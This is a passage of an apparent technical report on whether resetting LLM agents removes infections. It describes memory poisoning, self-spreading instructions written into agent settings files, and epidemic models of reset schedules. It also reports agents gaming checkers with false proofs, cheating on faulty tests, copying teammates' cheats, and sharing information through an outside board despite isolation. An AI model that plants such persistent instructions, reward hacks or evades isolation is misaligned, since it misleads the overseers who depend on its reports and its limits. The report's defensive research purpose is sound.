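| Restarting the agent's program | The context and anything else held only in working memory | Everything on disk |
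| Restoring the agent's own files | Instructions, settings and memory as well | The workspace and stolen credentials |
| Full rebuild from the clean image, with new credentials | All of the agent's own state | Other agents, outside services and any fault in the clean image |

Products differ in what a restart clears. One program may keep its tool registrations only in working memory, so that a restart removes them, while another saves them to disk and loads them again. The operator has to find out which a product does to know how thorough its reset is.

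*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) uses a simple test of whether planted text survives a restart. One conversation plants the text, the researchers restart the agent's gateway program, and a second, harmless conversation shows whether the text still affects the agent. The restart clears the first conversation from working memory but changes nothing on disk.

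### Asking a model to forget

The weakest reset, and the easiest to try, is to ask the model to ignore the earlier conversation. Suppose a user asks a model whether toads are frogs, and the model correctly says they are. The user then insists, more and more firmly, that toads and frogs are different species, until the model gives in. If the user now asks the model to ignore all that and answer from factual knowledge, it may still repeat the user's mistake, because the earlier messages are still in its context.

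*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many subjects. For each of 500 questions per set, Shnaidman fixed one wrong answer in advance and recorded the probability that the model gave it in a clean conversation, after the pressure, and after an attempted repair. The lasting effect is the probability after the repair minus the probability in the clean conversation.

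Asking a model to ignore the pressure sometimes works, but an operator can't count on it. With Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, the probability of the wrong answer was 9% in a clean conversation and 92% under pressure. After the request, it was still 75%, which is 66 percentage points above the clean value. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the same request lowered the probability from 93% to 11%, close to the clean value of 10%.

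Shnaidman paired seven models with two question sets and counted each of the 14 pairs as recovered only if five averages, including accuracy and the probability of the wrong answer, returned almost to their clean values.

| Attempted repair | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns against the earlier messages | 2 |
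| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts and the task replaces it | 12 |
| The pressure disappears from the context entirely | 14 |

The strict standard makes the verbal repairs look somewhat worse than they are. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, failed it on TruthfulQA even though the probability of the wrong answer had fallen to 11%, close to the 8% in a clean conversation. But on average the failures were large. Across all 14 pairs, the models still preferred the user's wrong answer 41% of the time after being asked to ignore the pressure.

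Removing some of the pressure only partly reduced its effect. For five pairs with large lasting effects, the average effect was 46 points with the whole conversation in place, 41 without the most forceful message, and 28 without the two most forceful. It dropped to about zero only when all the pressure was removed. An operator who trims an agent's context by hand would therefore have to find every contaminated message, including the mild ones.

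In one repair, Shnaidman left the conversation intact and added trusted evidence about the question, which raised accuracy from 37% to 93%. But the evidence came from the benchmark's answer key, and operators seldom have an answer key for an agent's task.

The study tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on multiple-choice questions, which are little like an agent's work. Newer models may follow a correction more reliably. The conversations also contained the models' own wrong answers, so part of the effect may come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. This makes no difference for a reset, which deletes those answers along with the rest of the conversation.

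Asking the model to check itself has the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences and instructions and then had models check their own answers. When they did so in the contaminated context, contamination fell from 100% to 55% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75% with GPT-4o mini and rose from 70% to 80% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that rise is two runs out of 20 and may be chance. When a separate call with a clean context did the checking, contamination fell on all eight models in the comparison, by 20 to 79%.

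Waiting for the influence to fade isn't reliable either. Wang found that on three models, planted preferences still shaped every answer after 20 turns. In three of 12 combinations of model and contamination type, the planted behavior was absent at first but appeared in all five runs by turn 20. A good answer right after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked.

### New session, old memory

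Starting a new session removes the whole conversation, and it was the only repair that always worked in Shnaidman's tests. But the models in those tests had no stored memory to read in the new session. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with long-term memory. They stored a false preference for a risky tool in that memory, then gave the agents ordinary tasks in new sessions. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two popular agent frameworks.

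With the planted entry in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97 to 100% of trials. They never chose it when the memory was empty or harmless. Because every session started with an empty history, the memory must have caused the difference. In a related test, the planted entry changed the order of steps in 53 to 69% of trials, so that an agent might transfer money before the audit that should come first.

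The default instructions made the attack easier by telling the agents to put stored preferences above the standard guidelines. But when Xu and colleagues removed that instruction in one framework, the success rate stayed at 94% or higher. Mixing the bad entry with 100 harmless ones also had little effect on the attack, which still succeeded 92 to 100% of the time.

The researchers also told agents to stop after they had used the risky tool, then gave them further tasks in the same session. The agents relapsed in every trial, with every model and framework. The correction only adds a message to the context, so the agent still retrieves the bad preference from memory each time a new task calls for it. To stop the relapses, someone has to delete the preference from memory.

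Some kinds of memory discard old text automatically, but this does not always remove planted instructions. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two types of memory, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. One was a sliding-window memory, which keeps only the most recent history. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared once newer text had filled the window, but an instruction designed to make the agent keep renewing it was still there after 20 unrelated tasks in every run.

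The other type is a searchable database, from which the agent retrieves the entries that best match its current task. The attack left about 240 copies among thousands of entries, compared with about 100 for ordinary planted instructions. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious. The researchers had exposed the agents to the poisoned source in 300 rounds of tasks, so this result doesn't show what a single encounter would do. Still, deleting one bad entry may not be enough, and an operator who finds a planted instruction in such a database should assume that there are more copies, perhaps in different words.

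Both studies found that rewriting text before it enters memory stops some infections. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a summarizing step cut the share of planted preferences that reached memory from nearly all to between 61 and 64%, but those that got through worked every time. Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when memory held the raw history, and in 3 to 15% when the agent stored only lessons drawn from it. Rewriting therefore makes a reset less urgent, but the operator still can't tell whether a particular memory is clean.

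### An infection that survived every restart

Instruction and settings files are a better place than memory to hide an infection, because the agent's program loads them at every start and gives them more authority. *AgentWorm* tested an infection of these files on an isolated network of agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. It ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful action, or 2,250 trials in all.

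A trial counted as a success only if the infection passed three tests:

1. **Persistence:** The victim wrote the infection into its own settings file.
2. **Execution:** After a restart, the victim carried out the harmful action. The researchers checked for traces of it on the machine and didn't rely on the agent's account.
3. **Propagation:** When the victim then received a routine request in a new conversation, its reply contained the infection.

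Overall, 63% of trials passed all three. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. An infected agent could try up to three times to convert its target, which raised the rate for every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 54% of first attempts succeeded, and retries raised the rate to 78%.

In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. They ran 90 trials, ten for each combination of route and harmful action, and the infection was still in the settings file after the fifth restart in all 90. The agents also acted on it in 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Startup triggers the harmful action in this kind of infection, so an operator who restarted an agent because it was behaving oddly would leave the infection in place and run the attacker's instruction again.

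The result is less surprising given that the program reads the settings file into the agent's instructions at each start without checking who wrote each line. A restart could have removed the infection only if the agent had noticed the infected lines and deleted them, and no agent did.

*AgentWorm* also compared defenses on four of the models. With no defense, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. Telling the agent in its instructions not to change the settings file at others' request reduced this to 37%. A brief warning worked far better in the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, making agents nearly immune, but those infections relied on persuasion, whereas *AgentWorm*'s often looked like routine set-up steps. Blocking unapproved system commands stopped all the harmful actions, but the infection still reached the settings file in 75% of trials and spread to other agents in 70%.

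A sandbox that discards all file changes when the session ends did work. No infection reached the real settings file, and the success rate fell to zero. In effect, the sandbox restores the agent's files from a clean copy after every session. The researchers measured spread in new conversations, so an agent might still infect others before its session ends. The sandbox also discards everything useful the agent wrote, which may be why none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could read had it switched on.

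Infections of this type have already appeared outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malicious code that compromised about 323 software packages in May 2026. It added start-up entries to the settings of coding agents and code editors, so that it ran again before the user typed anything. It then copied itself into other projects on the machine. Because it was ordinary code, it could spread without a model following its instructions. The paper concludes that neither clearing the conversation nor replacing the weights is enough, and that operators must inspect and rebuild start-up settings, editor tasks, add-ons and synchronized files.

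*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A malicious skill can write to the files that the agent reads at start-up, and in most cases the effect remains after the user uninstalls the skill. The agent cannot tell which lines the user wrote and which the skill inserted. Comparing the files with the clean image would show the difference, provided that the image is older than the skill.

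The operator has to reset these files in the right order. If the operator restores the settings file while the infected agent is still running, the agent can write the infection back from its context. The operator should stop the agent from outside, then restore the files and replace the credentials, and only then start a new session. Some files also serve more than one agent. In Hermes Agent, another program that *AgentWorm* tested, all sessions on a machine share one personality file, so every agent that reads it has to stop before the file is safe to restore.

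### Tools that keep their old names

An agent calls a tool by name, and a registry links that name to a program. The link lasts until something removes it. In Wang's example, an agent registers a data-cleaning tool and sets it to write dates with the year first. Another agent later calls a tool of the same name, expecting the month first, and gets dates in the wrong format. The log shows a successful call, so nobody has a reason to check the registry. A malicious plugin could link a trusted name to its own program in the same way.

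In Wang's experiments, contamination occurred only when this link between names and programs was active. With the link alone, it affected 95% of runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 45% with Llama 3.1 8B. Wang acknowledges that the lack of contamination without the link is partly a result of the experiment's design, because removing the names also removes the route by which contamination could enter.

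Wang also compared several resets by their effect on drift, a measure of how far an agent's behavior departs from normal.

| Treatment | Average drift | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.101 | – |
| Shortening the context | 0.090 | 11% |
| Periodic reset | 0.077 | 24% |
| Hard reset to the initial clean state | 0.067 | 33% |
| Periodic reset, plus a rollback whenever drift passes a limit | 0.053 | 47% |

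A return to the initial clean state left two-thirds of the drift, which is odd. The reset may have missed some of the contaminated state, or the measure may count ordinary variation between runs as drift. With only nine trials per treatment, the ranking could also be due to chance. Wang has withdrawn other results from the same comparison, including those on how much useful work each treatment preserved, because the underlying records no longer exist. The figures are a reason to test what a "hard reset" covers in a given system, but they are too limited to show how well resets work in general.

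### What do clean weights add?

Yang and colleagues define an agent's state as its weights plus its memory. In the agents they study, only the memory changes from one session to the next. The same is true of most agents in use, so reloading their weights replaces a file with an identical copy. An operator who worries that someone has tampered with the file can check it without a reload by using a fingerprint of the kind that Castro and Liskov's recovery program uses to check its code. Operators who rent a model from a company usually can't reload the weights.

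Reloading the weights matters when an agent is further trained on its own experience. Suppose a company trains its support agent every Friday on that week's conversations. An infection enters the agent's memory on a Wednesday, and the operator discovers it the following Monday. By then, Friday's training may have built some of the infected behavior into the weights, where searching the agent's files won't find it. The operator then has to restore the weights from before the infection, which also discards whatever the agent properly learned that Friday. The operator also has to remove the infected conversations from the training data, or the next round of training will teach the same behavior again.

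Restoring earlier weights works only if the operator can tell when the infection began. If it began two months ago, last week's weights would be infected too. The operator would need weights from before then, and a reason to believe that those were clean.

Even the oldest weights may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that training has put into the model and that appears only in response to some trigger. If the backdoor was there when the operator made the clean image, each reset restores it. Checking the weights against a fingerprint doesn't help, because a match shows only that they are the same as those in the image. Castro and Liskov's read-only code has the same limitation, but programmers can correct a bug once they know of it, whereas the owner of a model with a backdoor may need to retrain the model or switch to another.

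### Beyond the agent's own state

A full rebuild can't remove copies of the infection that the agent has already sent elsewhere. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments with an ideology of AI supremacy, infected agents wrote the ideology into their own memory, the team's shared workspace, a start-up script and the project's code. Restoring one agent's memory would have left the other copies for its teammates to read, and for the restored agent when it resumed work on the project.

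Messages are just as hard to clean up. A teammate's context may hold the infected conversation, and an unread message may be waiting for the restored agent. If a team of six shares one workspace and one messaging system, the operator can avoid immediate reinfection by stopping all six, restoring the workspace, deleting the waiting messages and restarting the agents together. This is a much larger interruption than restarting one agent, and the operator must know which agents have been in contact with each other.

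The list of contacts may be incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared information through an outside message board. Even if an operator had rebuilt one of those agents from a perfectly clean image, the board would still have held everything the others had posted.

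Resetting an agent does not undo its changes to outside services, which have to be repaired separately. The agent may have saved a document to a shared drive, scheduled a recurring job or changed a mailbox's rules. An operator can look for these changes in the service's logs, if the logs record which agent did what. If the changes are not found and reversed, the fresh agent will eventually open the shared drive and could be compromised by what the old one left there.

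## How often must agents be reset to contain an infection?

Rebuilding an agent from its clean image achieves little if its teammates soon infect it again. Whether resets contain an infection depends on how fast it spreads between agents and how fast resets clean the infected ones.

Epidemiologists describe repeated infection and recovery with the SIS model, named after the states an individual passes through: susceptible, infected and susceptible again. It suits illnesses such as flu, which leave no lasting immunity, and *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) notes that it applies equally well to computer viruses. The outcome depends on the reproduction number, the average number of others that one infected individual infects while almost everyone else is healthy. An outbreak can grow if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

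### A simple model of resets

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose that all agents are equally likely to meet, that a reset always cleans an agent completely, and that an infected agent infects b others per hour while most agents are clean. The reproduction number is then b times the average number of hours an agent stays infected.

If resets come at random, T hours apart on average, an infected agent waits T hours on average for its next one, however long ago the last one was. It infects bT others in that time. If the operator instead resets every agent exactly every T hours, with the agents' turns spread evenly over the interval, an infection can occur at any point between two resets. The infected agent then waits T/2 hours on average and infects bT/2 others.

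With b = 2, random resets must come less than 30 minutes apart on average to contain the infection, while the staggered timetable contains it with any interval under an hour. Random resets must be more frequent because they leave some long gaps, and an infection is more likely to start in a long gap than a short one.

An interval just below the limit still allows large outbreaks. If each infected agent infects R others on average, one initial infection leads to an average total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infections, including the first. With staggered resets, lengthening the interval from 30 to 54 minutes raises R from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average outbreak from two agents to ten.

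Above the limit, the infection can become permanent. Random resets an hour apart on average give R = 2, and the infection levels off when half the agents have it. Half of an infected agent's contacts are then already infected, so it infects only one other agent before its reset.

### Resetting everyone at once

The operator can also stop all the agents and restart them together. If nothing outside the agents stores the infection, this ends an outbreak of any size. The remaining risk is how far one seed can spread before the next reset. The infection grows exponentially while most agents are clean, so a seed that arrives just after a reset reaches about e^(bT) agents, including the seed. With b = 2, the three schedules compare as follows.

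| Interval | Others infected per agent, random resets | Others infected per agent, staggered resets | Agents reached before a simultaneous reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 min | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 30 min | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 60 min | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 69 min | 2.3 | 1.15 | 10 |

Suppose the group has 30 agents and the operator wants to keep fewer than a third infected, the limit for agreement among machines with Byzantine faults. The reset interval T must then be under ln(10)/2 = 1.15 hours, or about 69 minutes. With staggered resets at that interval, each infected agent would infect 1.15 others on average, so the infection could last indefinitely.

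Ten agents is an average, and some outbreaks grow faster. If infections happen at random moments, about one seed in three would lead to more than ten infected agents within 69 minutes. A reset interval of about 40 minutes would cut that chance to 5%. Both figures are somewhat conservative, because growth slows as the clean agents run out.

A replicated file service goes offline if all its machines restart together, but a team of coding agents can usually pause. If an operator runs several teams that rarely exchange messages with each other, it makes sense to restart each team as a unit and stagger the restarts so that only one team stops at a time.

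### Infections that outlast the reset

The figures so far are for resets that always work. If each reset instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, an infected agent on the staggered timetable stays infected for 0.61T on average rather than 0.5T, and the longest safe interval falls from 60 minutes to 49. More frequent resets can make up for independent failures.

Frequent resets can't contain an infection that persists in a place the reset doesn't restore. Suppose 10% of new infections lodge in a file that no reset restores. These agents stay infected through every reset and can keep infecting others indefinitely. If each infected agent infects two others per hour (b = 2), each of these agents creates 0.2 more durable infections per hour, and their number doubles about every three and a half hours. The reset interval T doesn't affect this growth, so no reset frequency is high enough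 to stop it. In *AgentWorm*'s restart test, 100% of infections were durable.

Resetting all agents at once also fails when the infection survives outside them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that never communicated directly but read files that other assistants had written. In one run, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and the chains that started from it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Some chains stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the files were still circulating. Restarting every assistant during such a pause would have changed little, since the next assistant to read the file would have started the outbreak again. The paper recommends screening the most widely shared files first.

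### The price in working time

On a staggered timetable, the longest interval between resets that can contain an infection is 2/b hours. A faster infection therefore requires more frequent resets, which use more of the agents' working time. If a reset stops an agent from working for three minutes, resetting it every hour uses 5% of its time, and every 30 minutes uses 10%.

| Others infected per hour (b) | Longest staggered interval | Working time lost to three-minute resets |
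| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60 min | 5% |
| 10 | 12 min | 25% |
| 20 | 6 min | 50% |
| 40 | 3 min | 100% |

These figures are the minimum time lost to resets. Halving the interval between resets to leave a safety margin doubles them, and they don't include the time an agent spends repeating work because it has lost its context. Resetting all agents simultaneously takes the same time per agent, but all work stops during the reset.

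Scheduled resets are therefore practical when an infection takes an hour or so to pass from one agent to the next. If it spreads within minutes, resets frequent enough to contain it would take up most of the agents' time, and the operator would have to slow the spread by other means.

### How fast do infections spread?

A harmful idea can spread through a group of agents in less than half an hour. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs and recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good technique. According to the website tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the trick appeared, and it then helped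 them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. Hourly resets would probably have come too late, and they would have left the false proofs in the library.

Most experiments measure infections per encounter rather than per hour. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if each encounter passes on an infection with probability p, the infection tends to grow once an infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In their tests of infections that made agents carry out an action, an agent with the infection in its standing instructions infected its partner 55% of the time. When the infection was only in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent didn't mention it.

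An operator could therefore reset agents after a set number of conversations. Suppose an agent is equally likely to catch the infection in any of the m conversations between two resets. It then has (m − 1)/2 conversations left on average, and the infection dies out if p(m − 1)/2 is below one. If p is 55%, agents must be reset at least every four conversations, and if p is 17%, at least every twelve. The reset has to restore the agent's files, because clearing the context after every encounter did not stop the spread in these experiments.

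Individual agents can also differ greatly from the average. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Resetting widely read assistants more often than the rest would prevent more infections than a uniform schedule with the same total downtime. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes an extreme case, a type of idealized network whose best-connected members have so many links that an epidemic can take hold at any transmission rate.

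Growth need not be exponential either. When assistants in those simulations read an infected file, they adopted the infection 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, so the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. For a group like this, e^(bT) overstates how far the infection spreads from a seed.

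Estimating b from past outbreaks is difficult too. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted the SIS model to the spread of alarm among simulated people in an evacuation. The ratio of transmission to recovery was fairly stable from run to run, but the data didn't determine either rate separately, and no single pair of rates matched both phases of the outbreak. The ratio shows whether an infection will grow under the current reset schedule, but an operator also needs the transmission rate to choose a new one.

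### Can cleanup alone stop AgentWorm?

*AgentWorm* projects how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents that each meet five others per interaction cycle. Depending on the model, 40 to 84% of attempted infections succeed, so an infected agent infects 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle while most agents are clean. In the paper's harshest cleanup scenario, half of all infected agents are cleaned every cycle, but 37 to 58% of agents remain infected in the long run. The paper concludes that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise."

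That conclusion doesn't follow from the projection, which tries only two cleanup rates, 5% and 50%. If R₀ is the number of others an agent infects per cycle and γ is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the paper's formula for the infected share in the long run is

infected share = 1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + R₀)

This reaches zero when γ = R₀/(1 + R₀). After one cycle, each infected agent has become 1 + R₀ infected agents, so cleanup must leave no more than one of them. The required γ is 2/3, or 67% per cycle, for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 4.2/5.2, or 81%, for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant.

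By the paper's own formula, frequent enough cleanup ends the outbreak. In the simple model, this means the operator would have to reset every agent, on a staggered timetable, at least once every 1.8 cycles for Kimi-K2.5 and every 1.2 cycles for Minimax-M2.5. This is easy if a cycle lasts a day but impractical if it lasts a minute.

The required share may be a little higher. The success rates count only agents that also carried out the harmful action, but some agents refused the action and still passed the infection on. Counting every agent that passed it on raises the required share from 67% to 73% for Kimi-K2.5 and from 81% to 83% for Minimax-M2.5.

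Cleanup becomes easier if agents meet fewer others or resist more often. Attacks succeed 65% of the time without the strictest protective instructions and 37% of the time with them. Putting these rates into the formula gives the share of infected agents that the operator must clean per cycle.

| Agents met per cycle | No protective instructions | Strictest instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 76% | 65% |
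| 2 | 57% | 43% |

Cleaning half the infected agents per cycle is enough only if the operator takes both measures. The paper's curves show a similar effect. At the average success rate, cleaning half the infected agents ends the outbreak if each agent meets only one other per cycle.

The paper's claims about what the cleanup has to reach are better supported. Its projection assumes that cleanup removes the whole infection from an agent, which an ordinary restart doesn't do. The sandbox it recommends instead of more cleanup amounts to resetting the files after every session.

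### Clean again, but no more resistant

An agent that restarts from the same clean image gains no immunity, so in Wu and colleagues' epidemic model a reset session can become infected again. Their reproduction number is the rate at which an infected agent passes work or messages to others, times the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behavior, divided by the recovery rate. Resets increase the recovery rate but don't change the chance of adoption.

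The researchers measured something close to that chance in 20 scenarios, called RogueHandoff-20, which cover areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. For each scenario, a model with weakened safeguards produced a record of unsafe work that stopped just before a prohibited action. The model under test then received this record, presented as its own earlier work, with a simple request to continue. A protected log recorded whether it carried out the action. For comparison, each model also received a normal task and a direct request to take the harmful action.

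| Model | Harm on normal task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A fresh GLM-5.3 agent that behaves perfectly in a test after its reset may still do harm more than half the time once it takes over a contaminated task. It refuses most direct requests to do harm, but this doesn't reliably predict how it will handle inherited work. The numbers are rough because each model tried each scenario only once per condition. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The unsafe records were also artificial, and those that agents produce on their own may be more or less persuasive.

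Shortening the inherited record greatly reduced harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm when it received 25, 50 or 75% of the record, although it often timed out or left the task unfinished. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all six cases of harm from shortened records occurred when the record ended with a complete action ready to run. A reset should therefore cancel any waiting action, because a program that restores the log and resumes from the last event could pass that action to the fresh agent.

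### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The agents in RogueHandoff-20 inherited a whole task, but a single example of a colleague's work can be enough to infect an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

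Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Removing most of the examples of cheating from the record would hardly help. In a separate experiment, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and 100% when it contained three. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

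Vaid also ran a test that resembles a reset. Agents worked on one problem and then a second, for which the record was empty. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only its predecessor's notes. The corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, so the new session removed most of the effect.

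This is encouraging evidence for resets, but the fresh agents had an empty record. In another experiment, agents started fresh on a problem whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, and all 84 copied it. A reset that leaves the shared record in place would therefore return the agent to the same position. Even a perfect reset would not prevent cheating by the 32% of agents who cheated without seeing anyone else do so.

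To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and the record had no labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The spread stopped when the agents moved on to another problem, where all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

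Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% instead of 30%. They worked best before anyone had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. A reset that clears the team's chat also deletes these warnings, so the operator should add them to the instructions that every agent restarts with.

It is often hard to tell whether agents picked up a behavior from each other or would have developed it anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this question about the OpenAI agents that exchanged information on an outside message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If that tendency comes from the weights, a reset agent can return to the behavior without any contact with the others.

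### One weakness in every copy

Agents on the same weights tend to fail on the same inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and considers the risk highest when every agent runs on the same base model, which is the usual and cheapest arrangement. This shared weakness makes b large, and resets don't reduce it. Replicated services can restart each machine with a differently arranged copy of its program, but an agent that restarts with the same weights and instructions is open to the same attacks as before.

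Running the agents on several models could slow an infection. Suppose an infected agent's message converts 80% of the agents that run on the same model and 10% of those that run on a different one. If all agents share one model, each contact creates 0.8 infections on average. With two models in equal numbers and free mixing, the average falls to 0.45, and with four models to 0.275. The operator could then wait about 1.8 times as long between resets with two models, and about 2.9 times as long with four. This benefit disappears if each team uses a single model and its agents talk mostly to each other.

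Mixing helps less if some models are more resistant than others regardless of who sends the message. On average, 62% of *AgentWorm* attempts would succeed against an even mix of Minimax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5, fewer than against Minimax-M2.5 alone but more than against Kimi-K2.5 alone. In that case, the reason to mix models is that nobody knows which one will be more vulnerable to the next attack. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

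A very resistant model can also help infected agents recover. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a warning about self-spreading ideas to some agents' instructions, those agents often persuaded infected partners to remove the infection from their own files. Even without this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the infection when the researchers planted it in its instructions, and it alerted the other agent. A few such agents in a group would give infected agents a second way to recover between resets.

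Models with different names may still share weaknesses, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this by counting how many different attacks are needed to break a given share of a group of models. In one test, they further trained 20 varied programs for recognizing handwritten digits on a single teacher model's answers. Fewer distinct attacks were then needed to break 85% of the group, although each program was individually about as easy to break as before. Language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also shared more weaknesses than the models they were built from.

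*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with teams of agents that write code, assess job candidates and review papers. Assigning the roles to models from different families did not remove the teams' shared blind spots. The experiments didn't involve a spreading infection, but they suggest that an operator should test whether an infection passes between two models before relying on their differences to stop it.

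Resistant agents also need a sound way to decide which messages to trust. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put four GPT-5.6 Sol agents in a group with three hostile agents that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence in them. Alone, the four solved every problem from a mathematics contest. When the group weighted answers by each sender's stated confidence, their accuracy fell to 10%. When each agent scored the incoming answers itself and dropped up to three that it rated below its own, accuracy was 93%.

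## What does an agent lose by starting afresh, and when does it gain?

Frequent resets leave an agent idle for minutes, and each fresh agent also has to repeat some of its predecessor's work because the results existed only in the old context. But agents may get worse as a run goes on, and if so, a new session could help even an uninfected agent.

### What a context holds

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a booking website that sometimes sells the same seat twice. Some of what it has learned would be easy to recover after a reset, because the code, the bug report and the error logs are still on disk and a fresh agent can reread them in a few steps.

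Decisions are harder to recover because files usually show the result without the reason. For example, an agent may have kept an odd-looking delay in the payment code because removing it broke refunds. Its successor sees the delay but not the reason for it, and may remove it. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a design for passing work between coding agents, therefore stores each decision with its reasons and sources, separately from the list of open tasks.

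Failed attempts often leave no trace. If the agent tried locking the seat table, found that it made no difference and undid the change, the files don't show the attempt. Compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary written by the model, can lose the same information. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instruction of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The instruction lists progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and critical data as things to include, but doesn't mention failed attempts.

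A reset can also interrupt a plan halfway. If the agent has changed only one of the three files that need changing, its successor has to work out whether the edit is the start of a good repair or a mistake.

The user's unstated wishes aren't in the files either. Someone who has complained twice about long explanations expects short ones from then on, but may have to complain again after a reset. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code now automatically saves memories relevant to the work and the user, which should preserve some of these preferences. Approvals need to be recorded more exactly. One of the summary prompts in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) calls for a record of each approval the agent requested and the exact answer it received. Without that record, a fresh agent has to ask again or guess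 what was approved.

If the agent was infected, its context is also evidence. It may show which message or file brought the infection in, what the agent did afterwards and whom it wrote to. Nobody can recreate this by repeating the work. Scheduled resets are meant for infections that nobody has noticed, so the operator can't tell which contexts will matter and should save a copy of every one somewhere the agent can't edit. Anthropic's hosted agents have an append-only event log that could serve as this copy. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) reports that the file for one very long session reached 351 megabytes.

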